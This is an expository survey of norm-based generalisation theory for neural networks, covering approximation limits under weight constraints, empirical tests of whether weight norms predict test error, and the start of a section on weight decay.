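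Suppose Q and P are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix. If we multiply the first row of Q by 1,000 and divide the first row of P by 1,000, every score stays the same. The product of their spectral norms rises from 1 to 1,000, but the spectral norm of QᵀP remains 1. This kind of rescaling therefore doesn't change a bound that uses the norm of QᵀP. The same applies to the two matrices that determine what information attention passes on.

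A product of spectral norms also cannot serve as a Lipschitz constant for attention. The attention score multiplies two inputs together, so making both ten times longer makes it 100 times larger, and no finite stretching factor holds for inputs of every length. Layer normalisation limits the length of the inputs, but it can greatly enlarge small differences between them. For example, it turns (1, 1.01) into (−1, 1) and (1.01, 1) into (1, −1), which makes the distance between the two vectors 200 times larger. A useful norm-based bound for a transformer therefore needs limits on the size and spread of the vectors inside the network as well as on the norms of its weights.

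## How much approximation power is lost by keeping weights small?

The loss depends on whether the limit applies to the norm product K or to each individual weight. The worst-case approximation error falls only slowly as K grows, however wide the network is, so limiting K can lose a lot of approximation power. With a limit on each weight, very little is lost as long as the network can have more layers, because a deep network can build large factors out of small ones.

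### Functions that need a large K

One reason to limit K is to protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs someone changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that if the network's output at some input is s and its Lipschitz constant is C, no change to that input shorter than s/C can reverse the sign of the output.

But K is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and limiting it also excludes some functions that are not steep. For example, |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) proves that a ReLU network of any width and depth needs a K of at least 2 to compute this function, where K is the product of the layers' largest row sums.

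For each function of one variable, the proof tracks the total change in slope from left to right plus the absolute values of the slopes at the far left and far right. This quantity is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for x and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|. A ReLU never increases it, and a layer multiplies it by at most the layer's largest row sum, so it is at most 2K for any network. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and m corners has the value 2m + 2, so K must be at least m + 1. With 99 corners, K must be at least 100, although the Lipschitz constant is still 1.

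Settling for an approximation does not help much. The same limit implies that, with K = 1, every ReLU network differs from |x| by at least 0.25 somewhere between −1 and 1. The function |x|/2 + 1/4 attains this minimum error.

Huster and colleagues also found that 95% of MNIST images differ from every image of a different digit by at least 0.98 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A function with a Lipschitz constant of about 2 could therefore classify these images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.49. When they trained two-layer networks with a penalty on K, the guaranteed protection against such changes was far weaker. Raising the penalty reduced accuracy and eventually stopped improving the protection. The guarantees were similar on training and test images, which suggests that the protection was weak because the networks could not represent a good enough function, not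 because they overfitted.

The loss of approximation power is partly due to the ReLU. In 2019 Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse studied an activation that sorts pairs of numbers. A network with this activation can compute |x| with K = 1, as the larger of x and −x. They proved that such networks with K = 1 can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. But the estimation error of such a rich class can't fall like K/√n when there are more than two inputs.

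### How fast the error falls as K grows

Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks*, measured how much approximation power ReLU networks lose in general when their weights are kept small. They also measure weight size by the product of the layers' largest row sums, counting the biases as part of the rows. Their target functions take d inputs between 0 and 1 and have smoothness α, where α = 1 means a slope of at most 1. They define the error as the largest error at any input for the hardest target function.

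- **Upper bound.** The error is at most of order K^(−α/(d+1)), if the width is at least of order K^((2d+α)/(2d+2)) and the depth is at least about 2 log₂ d.
- **Lower bound.** If d is above 2α, the error is at least of order (K√L)^(−2α/(d−2α)), whatever the width.

For ten inputs and α = 1, the exponents of K are −1/11 and −1/4. At a fixed depth, halving the error therefore requires K to grow by a factor of 16 to 2,048 on average. The paper also gives the constant in the lower bound for α = 1. With ten inputs, ten hidden layers and K = 10,000, some target has an error of at least 0.0037, however wide the network is.

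The upper bound comes from a direct construction that divides the cube of inputs into a grid with N cells along each side, approximates the target near each grid point by a polynomial, and joins the pieces with bumps of width about 1/N. Each bump needs a slope of about N, and there are about N^d bumps, so K is of order N^(d+1). The error is of order N^(−α), which is K^(−α/(d+1)). The construction is wasteful because K sums over all the bumps, although only a few are active at any one input.

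The lower bound uses Rademacher complexity in reverse. A class that can approximate many different functions must be able to match random signs, and a small K prevents that. The paper's proof counts functions that are far apart, but a shorter argument gives the same exponent:

1. Place a small bump at each of m = N^d grid points, pointing either up or down. A bump of width 1/N can have a height of order N^(−α) and still belong to the class of targets, so every one of the 2^m patterns is a possible target.
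2. Suppose that for each pattern some network comes within half a bump's height of the target. At every grid point, its output then has the right sign and a size of at least half the height. The Rademacher complexity of the networks on these points is therefore at least of order N^(−α).
3. The bound of Golowich and colleagues, in its version for row sums, limits this complexity to order K√L/√m, which is K√L · N^(−d/2).
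4. For large N these two statements contradict each other, because N^(−d/2) shrinks faster than N^(−α) when d is above 2α. The contradiction begins when N is of order (K√L)^(2/(d−2α)). At that N, some target must have an error of order N^(−α), which is the lower bound.

Jiao and colleagues did not close the gap between their bounds, but they suggested bit extraction as a way to narrow it. Yunfei Yang and Ding-Xuan Zhou later used two-layer networks to improve the upper bound to order K^(−2α/(d+3−2α)) for α below (d+3)/2. In the example, the improved bound lowers the factor of 2,048 to about 45.

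*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) extends the analysis to other activations. Its lower bound has the same exponents. Its upper bound is of order W^(−α/d) + 1/K, provided that K is at least a constant times W, but the proof does not support the 1/K term. The construction gives an error of order K^(−1/(D+d/α)) at best, where D is log₂ d rounded up. For ten inputs and α = 1, the exponent is −1/14, slightly worse than the original −1/11 for ReLU networks.

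Extra units can sometimes take the place of a large K. Jiao and colleagues approximate x² between 0 and 1 with a single hidden layer of k ReLU units, each adding a little to the slope. The error is at most 1/(2k²), and K stays at 3 for every k. They compare this with Yarotsky's deep construction, which adds up sawtooth functions of increasing frequency.

| Largest error | One hidden layer | Deep sawtooth network |
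|---|---|---|
| 10^(−4) | 71 units, K = 3 | 12 hidden layers of width 13, K about 66 |
| 10^(−8) | 7,072 units, K = 3 | 26 hidden layers of width 27, K about 3,400 |

With a smooth activation, Maiale and colleagues need only two units for the approximation itself, but K must grow in proportion to 1/error. If K is limited, approximating this function therefore takes more units. For the hardest targets, the lower bound applies, and no number of units is enough.

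### Choosing K for a given sample

A larger K lowers the approximation error but raises the bound on the estimation error, so there is a best value in between. Jiao and colleagues calculated it for ERM with squared loss and outputs that stay between −1 and 1. Apart from constants and a factor of log n, the expected squared error above the noise is at most

K^(−a) + K/√n, with a = 2α/(d + 1)

The first term is the square of the approximation bound, and the second comes from the Rademacher complexity at a fixed depth. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

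K = (a√n)^(1/(a+1))

so the best K is of order n^((d+1)/(2d+4α+2)). Both terms are then of order n^(−α/(d+2α+1)).

Take three inputs, α = 1 and a million examples. Then a = 1/2 and √n = 1,000.

| K | Approximation term | Estimation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 63 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The best K is 63. It grows like n^(1/3), so a thousand times as much data raises it to 630, but the sum falls by a factor of only about 3. With 100 inputs, the bound falls like n^(−1/103), so it hardly improves with more data.

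The theorem sets a minimum width but no maximum, so it also covers networks with more weights than examples. Instead of limiting K, one can add a penalty of about K/√n to the training error. Jiao and colleagues prove the same rate with this penalty when the labels have no noise.

These rates are pessimistic. For three inputs and α = 1, they give an error of order n^(−1/6), while the best possible methods achieve n^(−2/5). Much of the difference comes from the proof. Yang and Zhou combined their better approximation bound with a sharper bound on the estimation error. They showed that ERM with a suitable limit on the norm comes within logarithmic factors of the best rate, even when the network has far more weights than examples.

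### Capping every weight at 1

A limit on the weight magnitude B is a much weaker restriction, since even B = 1 allows a K of about W^L.

Schmidt-Hieber's regression theorem, which the risk bound for large weights builds on, assumes that no weight exceeds 1. This limit is meant to keep the theory close to practice, where engineers start training from small random weights and the trained weights usually stay fairly small. Even with the limit, networks with a depth of order log n and few non-zero weights come within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate, including for targets built up from simpler functions.

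Extra layers can replace large weights exactly. For example, take any ReLU network with one input, width 20, five layers and weights up to 1,000. A network of the same width with 20 layers and no weight above 1 can compute the same function:

1. Divide every weight by 1,000 and every bias in layer k by 1,000^k. This divides the output by 1,000^5, or 10^15.
2. Add 15 layers. Ten units in each layer hold copies of the positive part of the output, and the other ten hold copies of the negative part.
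3. Each unit adds up the ten copies from the layer before, with weights of 1. Every extra layer therefore multiplies the output by 10, and 15 of them restore the lost factor.

In general, replacing large weights with extra layers takes L log B/log(W/2) more layers for an even width W, so the depth grows only logarithmically with B. This also explains why the narrow networks of Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir need about WL times as many parameters when their weights are kept small. That factor is on the order of the logarithm of the large weights being replaced.

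For functions of one input, the loss from a cap of 1 is known almost exactly. Ou and Bölcskei consider targets on the interval from 0 to 1 with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. For ReLU networks with no weight above 1, the worst-case error is of order

1/(W²L² log W)

The lower bound follows from counting bits. Approximating every such target to within ε takes about 1/ε bits, and by the rounding argument, the networks carry about W²L · [L log W + log(1/ε)] bits. The two counts are equal when ε is of the order shown.

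Even with unlimited weights, the error for width W and depth L is at least of order 1/(W²L²(log W + log L)). Removing the cap on weight size can therefore reduce the error by at most a factor of 1 + log L/log W, apart from constants. This factor is 2 when W = L.

However, the small weights have to be very precise. A network of fixed width has about L weights but has to store about L² bits, so each weight needs about L binary digits.

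### Regression with weights of at most 1

The same approximation result gives a regression theorem. Ou and Bölcskei fix the width, let the depth L grow like n^(1/6), truncate the outputs to [−1, 1], and apply ERM.

- The approximation error is of order 1/L², or n^(−1/3), and its square is of order n^(−2/3).
- The logarithm of the covering number is of order L², or n^(1/3). Dividing by n gives n^(−2/3) again.

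The expected squared error is therefore of order n^(−2/3), and no method can achieve a better rate for these targets. The bound has no logarithmic factor because the weights do not grow with n and the depth is just large enough to balance the two terms. For a million examples, the bound is 0.0001 times an unspecified constant that depends on the noise.

The balancing calculation with K gives only n^(−1/4) log n for the same targets, because its proof is less sharp and limiting K is a stricter constraint than capping single weights. With a fixed width and a depth of order n^(1/6), K can still grow exponentially with n^(1/6) under the cap on single weights. A bound proportional to K would therefore be useless for these networks, so a guarantee has to come from counting rounded weights.

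### Making a network smaller

Although extra layers can easily replace large weights, the reverse exchange is expensive. Ou and Bölcskei asked what it takes for a smaller class of ReLU networks to approximate every network in a larger class. If the worst-case error is at most ε, the covering number of the smaller class at distance ε must be at least that of the larger class at distance 4ε. Apart from constants, the smaller networks must therefore satisfy

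W₂²L₂ [L₂ log(W₂B₂) + log(1/ε)] ≥ W₁²L₁ [L₁ log(W₁B₁) + log(1/ε)]

where the subscript 1 marks the larger networks and 2 the smaller ones. Suppose we want to reduce the width from 100 to 10, with 100 layers in both cases, B₁ = 1 and ε = 0.01. The factor W² falls by a factor of 100, so the bracket has to grow by a factor of 100. Without the constants, B₂ must be about 10^200. The constants in the two covering bounds are so far apart that this number only illustrates how steep the exchange is.

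If the smaller class must reproduce every network exactly, W₂²L₂ must be at least a constant times W₁²L₁, however large the weight bound B₂ is. These limits apply to whole classes, so a particular trained network may still be easy to compress.

### Targets that need only small weights

For some targets, even a strict limit on the weights costs little. In 1993 Andrew Barron described a large class of them in *Universal approximation bounds for superpositions of a sigmoidal function*. Write the target as a combination of waves, multiply the size of each wave by its frequency, and call the total C. For inputs within a distance r of zero, a network with k sigmoid units can approximate the target with a root-mean-square error of at most

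2rC/√k

The absolute values of the network's output weights add up to at most 2rC. The proof shows that such a target, apart from a constant, is an average of step functions multiplied by at most 2rC. Maurey's sampling argument then replaces this average with k randomly chosen steps. The hidden weights must be large enough to make each sigmoid close to a step, but a size of order √k log k suffices.

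Halving the error takes four times as many units, whether there are ten inputs or a thousand, because the exponent of k does not depend on the number of inputs. If we choose k features in advance and train only the output weights, the worst-case error over the same class cannot fall faster than k^(−1/d) with d inputs. With ten inputs, halving that error takes about 1,000 times as many features.

Barron's 1994 paper added the estimation error and found the best network size. With A = 2rC and natural logarithms, the expected squared error is at most of order

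A²/k + (kd log n)/n

The first term falls as the number of units k grows and the second rises, and they are equal when k = A√(n/(d log n)). For A = 2, ten inputs and a million examples, this gives 170 units, with each term about 0.024, so the total is about 0.05, ignoring constants. With 100 inputs instead of ten, the best size is 54 units and the total is about 0.15.

However, C can grow with the number of inputs d. For the bell-shaped function e^(−|x|²/2), it is at most √d, but for other functions it can grow exponentially. A function with enough continuous derivatives has a finite C, but for ten inputs this guarantee requires seven. Many targets with slope at most 1 have an infinite C, so Barron's result does not contradict the slow rates for that general class.

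### Weights that jump when the target changes

Approximation theorems guarantee that good weights exist, but not that training can find them. Yarotsky's 2018 paper *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* identified one obstacle. For targets with d inputs and slope at most 1, fixed-depth ReLU networks with p weights can reach an error of order p^(−1/d) using weights that change continuously with the target. Very deep networks of fixed width can reach p^(−2/d), the best possible order. With ten inputs, halving the error then takes 32 times as many weights instead of 1,024 times as many. But at any rate faster than p^(−1/d), the weights must depend discontinuously on the target, so a tiny change in the target can require a large change in the weights.

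A topological argument, which goes back to Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli, explains why. For one input, it runs as follows:

1. Place p + 1 triangular bumps side by side between 0 and 1. With slopes of 1 and −1, each has a height of 1/(2(p + 1)).
2. Multiply each bump by its own number between −1 and 1, with at least one of these numbers equal to 1 or −1. The possible lists of numbers form the surface of a cube in p + 1 dimensions.
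3. Suppose the p weights depend continuously on the target. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from this surface to lists of p numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. So there is a target f for which f and −f get the same weights.
4. One network then has to approximate both f and −f. At the peak of a full-height bump these differ by 1/(p + 1), so the network is off by at least 1/(2(p + 1)) for one of them.

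With 99 weights, the error is at least 0.005 for some target. This bound holds for any activation, depth or weight size.

Bit extraction avoids this limit because a small change in the target can make a weight jump. Suppose the binary digits of one weight store whether the target rises (1) or falls (0) on four successive short intervals, and the weight is 0.1011. If the target is almost flat on the first interval, a tiny change in it can turn the rise into a fall. The weight then becomes 0.0011, dropping from 0.6875 to 0.1875 in decimal.

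Capping the weights does not stop them from jumping as the target changes. The networks of Ou and Bölcskei have no weight above 1, but at a fixed width their error is of order 1/p², where p is the number of weights, so their weights must depend discontinuously on the target. When a network with a smooth activation is trained by gradient descent from fixed initial weights, with a fixed step size and number of steps, its final weights depend continuously on the training labels. If the labels are also noise-free and the inputs are fixed, its worst-case error cannot fall faster than p^(−1/d) as p grows.

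## Does weight size predict the test error of real networks?

A bound based on weight size can be useful for a real network if it is low enough to guarantee something about the test error. A bound that is too large for that can still be useful if it ranks networks correctly, with higher values for those that generalise worse. For standard deep networks, norm-based bounds are too large to give such a guarantee, by factors that range from hundreds of thousands to about 10^29. Some norms usually rank networks correctly, while others usually rank them backwards.

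### How large the bounds are

Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, calculated an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of the loss for two-layer networks they had trained on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. They adapted the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky to convolutional layers and used a margin of 1. Their bound is the product of four factors.

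| | Width 32 | Width 1,024 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms of the weights and data | 58,000 | 376,000 | 1.3 million |
| Logarithmic term | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Numerical constant | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Sample size, (ln n)/√n | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Bound | 470,000 | 3.5 million | 12.9 million |
| Training accuracy | 32% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Test accuracy | 21% | 29% | 31% |

The bound on the test error contains twice the complexity, so a guarantee would require a complexity below 0.5. Better constants would not be enough, because even without the constant and the logarithmic term, the bound is about 2,800 at width 32 and 64,000 at width 8,192. If the norms and ln n stayed the same, the widest network would need about 8 × 10^18 images to bring the full bound down to 1.

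Most of the growth with width comes from the first layer. Its term adds up how far the hidden units' weights have moved from their starting values and multiplies the sum by the spectral norm of the second layer. This term grows 60-fold from the narrowest network to the widest, while the second layer's term grows 2.5-fold.

The table also shows why the test error should be distinguished from the gap between training and test error. From width 32 to width 1,024, the gap rises from 11 to 71 percentage points, and the bound rises too. From width 1,024 to width 8,192, the gap falls slightly, but the bound nearly quadruples. The test error falls at both steps, so ranking the three networks by the bound gives the reverse of their order by test error.

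For an 18-layer residual network without normalisation layers, the same kind of bound was 1.0 × 10^10 on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 × 10^13 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Graf and colleagues then retrained the network with limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant and its distance from the starting weights. On Tiny ImageNet, the bound fell by a factor of 50,000 and test error stayed at 62%. Training error rose from 0 to 41%, so the gap between training and test error shrank from 62 to 21 points. Most of the original weight size therefore helped the network fit the training images without improving its predictions on new ones.

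Path norms are even larger. Gonon and colleagues measured a path norm of 1.3 × 10^30 for a standard ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Their theorem multiplies the path norm by about 0.1, so it would have to be below about 10 for the bound to be informative. For deeper ResNets, the calculation exceeded the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3 × 10^38. The path norm is so large because it counts every path through the network as active and ignores cancellation between paths. Pruning, which removes the smallest weights, reduced the ResNet18's path norm to about 10^17 after 19 rounds. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks had higher test accuracy than the original.

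Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, knew of no published non-vacuous margin-based bound for deep networks. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, still describe norm-based bounds as generally vacuous. Ledent and colleagues varied the width of the fully connected layers of a CIFAR-10 network from 100 to 1,000, fixing all spectral norms at 1 to limit the effect of the norm product. Their rank-based bounds grew more slowly with width than earlier bounds, which is closer to how the true error behaves.

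### Ranking thousands of networks

A vacuous bound could still be a good guide to which of two networks generalises better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures do this. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (which switches off random units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They then trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every combination, which gave 2,187 networks. Repeated runs and a second dataset, photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks and gave similar results.

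Each run stopped when the training loss reached 0.01. Nearly all the networks then had a training accuracy above 99%, so ranking them by the gap between training and test error is almost the same as ranking them by test error.

The study scores a measure by Kendall's τ. A pair of networks is in the right order if the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. Without ties, τ is the share of all pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one −1.

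A single τ for all pairs can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that reflects only depth, and is otherwise random, would score 0.36 in their experiment. They therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results for each setting. The mean of these seven averages is 0.11 for the depth-only measure. The table gives the averages for four of the settings and the τ for all pairs.

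| Measure | Learning rate | Dropout | Depth | Width | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.67 | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| Frobenius distance from the start | −0.72 | −0.83 | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.17 | −0.52 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Path norm | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Number of parameters | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
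| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The spectral-norm bound puts about 77% of all pairs in the wrong order. The path norm puts about 69% in the right order and has a positive score for all seven settings, but its score for the learning rate is close to zero. The best measure in the table, which is not a norm, reflects how small a change relative to the size of the weights is enough to raise the training error to 10%.

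### Why a norm can rank networks backwards

A norm ranks networks backwards when a setting increases the norm and also improves generalisation. Three settings illustrate this.

- **Learning rate.** In these experiments, a higher learning rate usually gave a smaller gap. Larger steps can also carry the weights further from their starting values, which increases both the distance from the start and the spectral-norm bound.
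- **Depth.** Deeper networks had smaller gaps, but every extra layer adds a factor to the product of spectral norms. The networks had 7, 13 or 25 layers. If each layer had a spectral norm of 2, the products would be 128, 8,192 and about 34 million.
- **Width.** Wider networks had slightly smaller gaps, but norms that add up contributions from all the units tend to grow with width. The scores for width are close to zero, partly because width made little difference to the gap.

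Dropout has a similar effect. More dropout usually reduced the gap, but Jiang and colleagues suspect that it also increased several of the norms.

These correlations do not show that larger weights improve generalisation. The learning rate may reduce the test error in some other way that outweighs any harm from larger weights. For the same reason, the path norm's high score for depth does not show that a small path norm causes good generalisation. That score also may not hold for other networks. The deeper networks in this study had smaller path norms, but the path norms of Gonon and colleagues' pretrained ResNets roughly increase with depth, even though the deeper ResNets are more accurate.

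Averages can also hide complete failures. If a measure always predicts the effect of nine changes correctly and always gets a tenth wrong, its average error is only 10%, but it is useless to an engineer who wants to make the tenth change. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) therefore looked at the worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They made 1,600,000 ranking evaluations of 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, and counted how often each measure moved in the opposite direction to the generalisation error. Every measure was always wrong in at least one experimental condition. On the house numbers alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions.

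Norms predict test error better in some comparisons. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that margin-based bounds are correctly higher for CIFAR than for the easier MNIST, and higher for wrong labels than for true ones. *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) reports that, once a convolutional network performed well, its bound moved with the gap during training on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). The bound was also lower for deeper networks, which had smaller gaps. These experiments vary fewer things than the large studies, so they show only that a norm can follow the error in a limited setting.

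### A more recent test

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can alter them drastically while barely changing the test error. Their main example is the path norm, the best of the norms in the earlier ranking study. They trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate.

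With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 10^5 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and the same learning rate, the path norm fluctuated near 0.1. When Zhang and Louis lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, it started between 10^5 and 10^6 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test errors were similar in all three cases.

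The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all the training labels. It declined slowly with stochastic gradient descent but rose with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis mislabeled a growing share of 10,000 training images, which raises the test error. Whether the path norm rose or fell as that share grew was reversed by a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate.

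Zhang and Louis argue that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimiser only if that choice changes the function in a way that affects the test error. They also prove that in networks with normalisation layers, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights become far larger under one of them. Any measure that depends on the raw size of those weights then gives different values for the same function.

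Stability is not enough either. The parameter count was among the most stable measures in their tests, since changing the optimiser cannot affect it, but it is the same whether a network is trained on true or random labels.

### Norms that grow with the training set

More training data usually lowers the test error, so a useful bound should fall as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several norm-based bounds rise instead. For deep networks of width 128, the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.94, where n is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data made them at least 8.7 times as large. The bounds contain a factor of 1/√n, which falls by a factor of about 3 over the same range, so the rest of each bound, which depends on the norms and margins, must have become at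 least 27 times as large.

The problem was smaller in shallow networks. With one hidden layer of 50,000 units, the main term of one bound fell like n^(−0.066), where n is the number of training examples, while the test error fell like n^(−0.35). Ten times as much data would reduce the bound's main term by 14% and the test error by 55%.

The bounds also depend on the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each training step. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* reports that smaller batches lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. With larger batches, the bounds behaved better as n grew. The suggested reason is that small batches make the weight updates noisier, and the resulting movement increases norm-based measures of capacity. The bounds' growth with n therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

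### An example that defeats two-sided bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter also asked whether a better norm could solve the problem. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once. A two-sided one limits the gap in both directions. They constructed a case in which every two-sided bound fails, even if the class contains only the classifiers that training actually produces. With convenient numbers, it works as follows:

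1. Each input has one useful feature, equal to 2y/√n, where the label y is +1 or −1. It also has D noise features, which are independent Gaussians whose squares add up to about 32.
2. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which sets the weight vector of a linear classifier to the sum of y_i x_i over the n examples. The useful feature gets the weight 2√n, so it adds 4 to the margin of every input.
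3. On a new input, the noise features add a random number with mean zero and variance 1,024n/D. If D = 1,024n, the variance is 1. The classifier is wrong only if this number is below −4, which happens for about 3 inputs in 100,000.
4. Now reverse the sign of every noise feature in the training set and keep the labels. The new sample is exactly as likely as the original. But the weights contain a copy of each example's noise, so the reversed noise changes each margin by about −32. All the margins are now about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

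The classifier has almost no test error, yet it misclassifies every point in a reversed sample, which is equally typical. A two-sided bound that covers all such classifiers on all typical samples must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between test error and sample error. Nagarajan and Kolter observed a similar failure in a ReLU network they trained to separate points on two concentric spheres.

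There are at least three ways to avoid the problem in the example. One is to use a one-sided bound, which limits only how far the test error exceeds the training error. The example does not contradict such a bound, because the test error is lower than the training error on the reversed sample. Another is to cover only functions that fit the sample exactly, which excludes this classifier on the reversed sample. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* does this for linear regression.

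The third way, which Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proposed in 2020, is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained classifier. In the example, we can make the substitute by setting all the noise weights to zero. This classifier depends on a single feature, so an ordinary bound works well for it. Its predictions differ from the original's on only about 3 in 100,000 new inputs.

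The example proves that two-sided uniform convergence can fail for a classifier that generalises well. It does not prove this for networks trained on real photographs, because nobody can reverse the "noise" in a photograph and know that the result is equally likely.

### Limits on every measure

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for all learning algorithms and all data distributions. The paper proves that if a model class is rich enough to fit the training data in many ways, no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained network can be uniformly tight. This result also applies to one-sided bounds.

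A formula that uses only a network and its training set cannot reliably predict test error, because the same network and training set can occur with different test errors. Suppose a network fits all the training labels in a two-class task. If the labels follow the rule that the network has learned, its test error is 0. If the labels of all possible inputs are random, the network has memorised the training set and its test error is 50%. When the network and training set are the same in both cases, the formula gives the same prediction, which is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Norms, margins and sharpness are all formulas of this kind.

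A bound may also use knowledge of the learning algorithm. But Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns certain sets of distributions well, no bound can be tight for it on every distribution.

These theorems do not rule out bounds that are tight for some networks and loose for others. A bound that is accurate for real networks has to be tighter for the kind of function that real data produce than for other functions.

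### Bounds that give useful numbers

Compression bounds, such as the description-length bound that Wilson uses, favour networks with short descriptions. Bazinet and colleagues report that Sanae Lotfi and others extended such a bound to the losses of language models in 2024.

If the largest and smallest possible losses differ by r, the limit on the gap is r times Wilson's limit, apart from a small logarithmic term. For r = 1, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the gap for a model described in 100,000 bits is at most 19 percentage points. A model with 100 million 32-bit weights would take 3.2 billion bits without compression, and the bound would be vacuous with fewer than about 1.1 billion examples.

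The 2024 method therefore keeps the description short from the start by training only low-rank changes to the weight matrices and further restricting these changes to a small number of adjustable parameters. The number of bits replaces the weight norm, so the size of a weight matters only if it affects how many digits are needed to store it.

Zhang and Louis doubt that such bounds explain generalisation. They examined a 2022 version and found that compression raised the training error considerably, and that this error made up much of the bound. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term, before division by n, hardly changed with the size of the training set. The guarantee still holds for the compressed network, but the bound is close to the test error largely because the compressed network's training error is close to it.

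A compression bound also does not apply to the original network. Bazinet and colleagues solve this with a surrogate, a simpler model that makes similar predictions. If the original network is wrong on an input, then either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

test error of the network ≤ test error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

A bound for simple models limits the first term, the surrogate's error. We can estimate the second, the rate at which the two models disagree, from fresh unlabelled data. For example, suppose the surrogate's error is at most 12% and the models disagree on 3% of 10,000 unlabelled inputs. If we allow 1.2 percentage points for sampling error, the original network's test error is at most 16.2%, however large its weights are.

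Researchers tested three kinds of surrogate, each of which replaces the weight norm with a different quantity. Model compression uses the number of bits. PAC-Bayes uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of weights before and after training. Sample compression uses the number of training examples that determine the model. If 1,000 of 50,000 examples determine the model, then with probability at least 95%, its test error is at most about 22 percentage points above its error on the other 49,000.

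Bazinet and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds without changing the target networks or their training. These networks included a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2 on positive and negative product reviews. But if the extra data have labels, an ordinary test is simpler and more accurate. With 10,000 labelled examples, the same allowance of 1.2 points is enough to bound the network's error directly.

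For comparison, Zhang and Louis use a bound based on the probability P that a network with random weights fits all n training labels, rather than on weight norms. Ignoring small terms, the bound says that the error is at most about ln(1/P)/n when this ratio is small. With 10,000 examples and P = e^(−1,000), the bound is about 10%. In their experiments on two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was close to the test error, ranked the datasets correctly and fell at about the right rate as n grew. However, they estimate P from a model of infinitely wide networks, so the bound cannot reflect the optimiser or the features a particular network learns.

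Li and Xu measure complexity by the effective dimension of the learned features instead of the norm product. In their experiments, this measure fell as the networks grew, even though the parameter count rose. Most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had features with an effective rank near zero.

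## What keeps weights small in training, and is that why it helps?

Engineers keep weights small mainly with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Gradient descent can also reach a solution with small weights without any penalty on their size. The classical explanation for why small weights help is that they limit capacity and so reduce variance. This is correct for linear models and consistent with experiments on language models that train repeatedly on the same text. When a language model sees each text only once, weight decay seems to help mainly by changing the size of the training steps relative to the weights.

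### How weight decay works

Weight decay began as a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector w. Training minimises the training error plus (λ/2)|w|², where λ sets the strength. The gradient of the penalty is λw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η becomes

new w = (1 − ηλ)w − η × (gradient of the training error)

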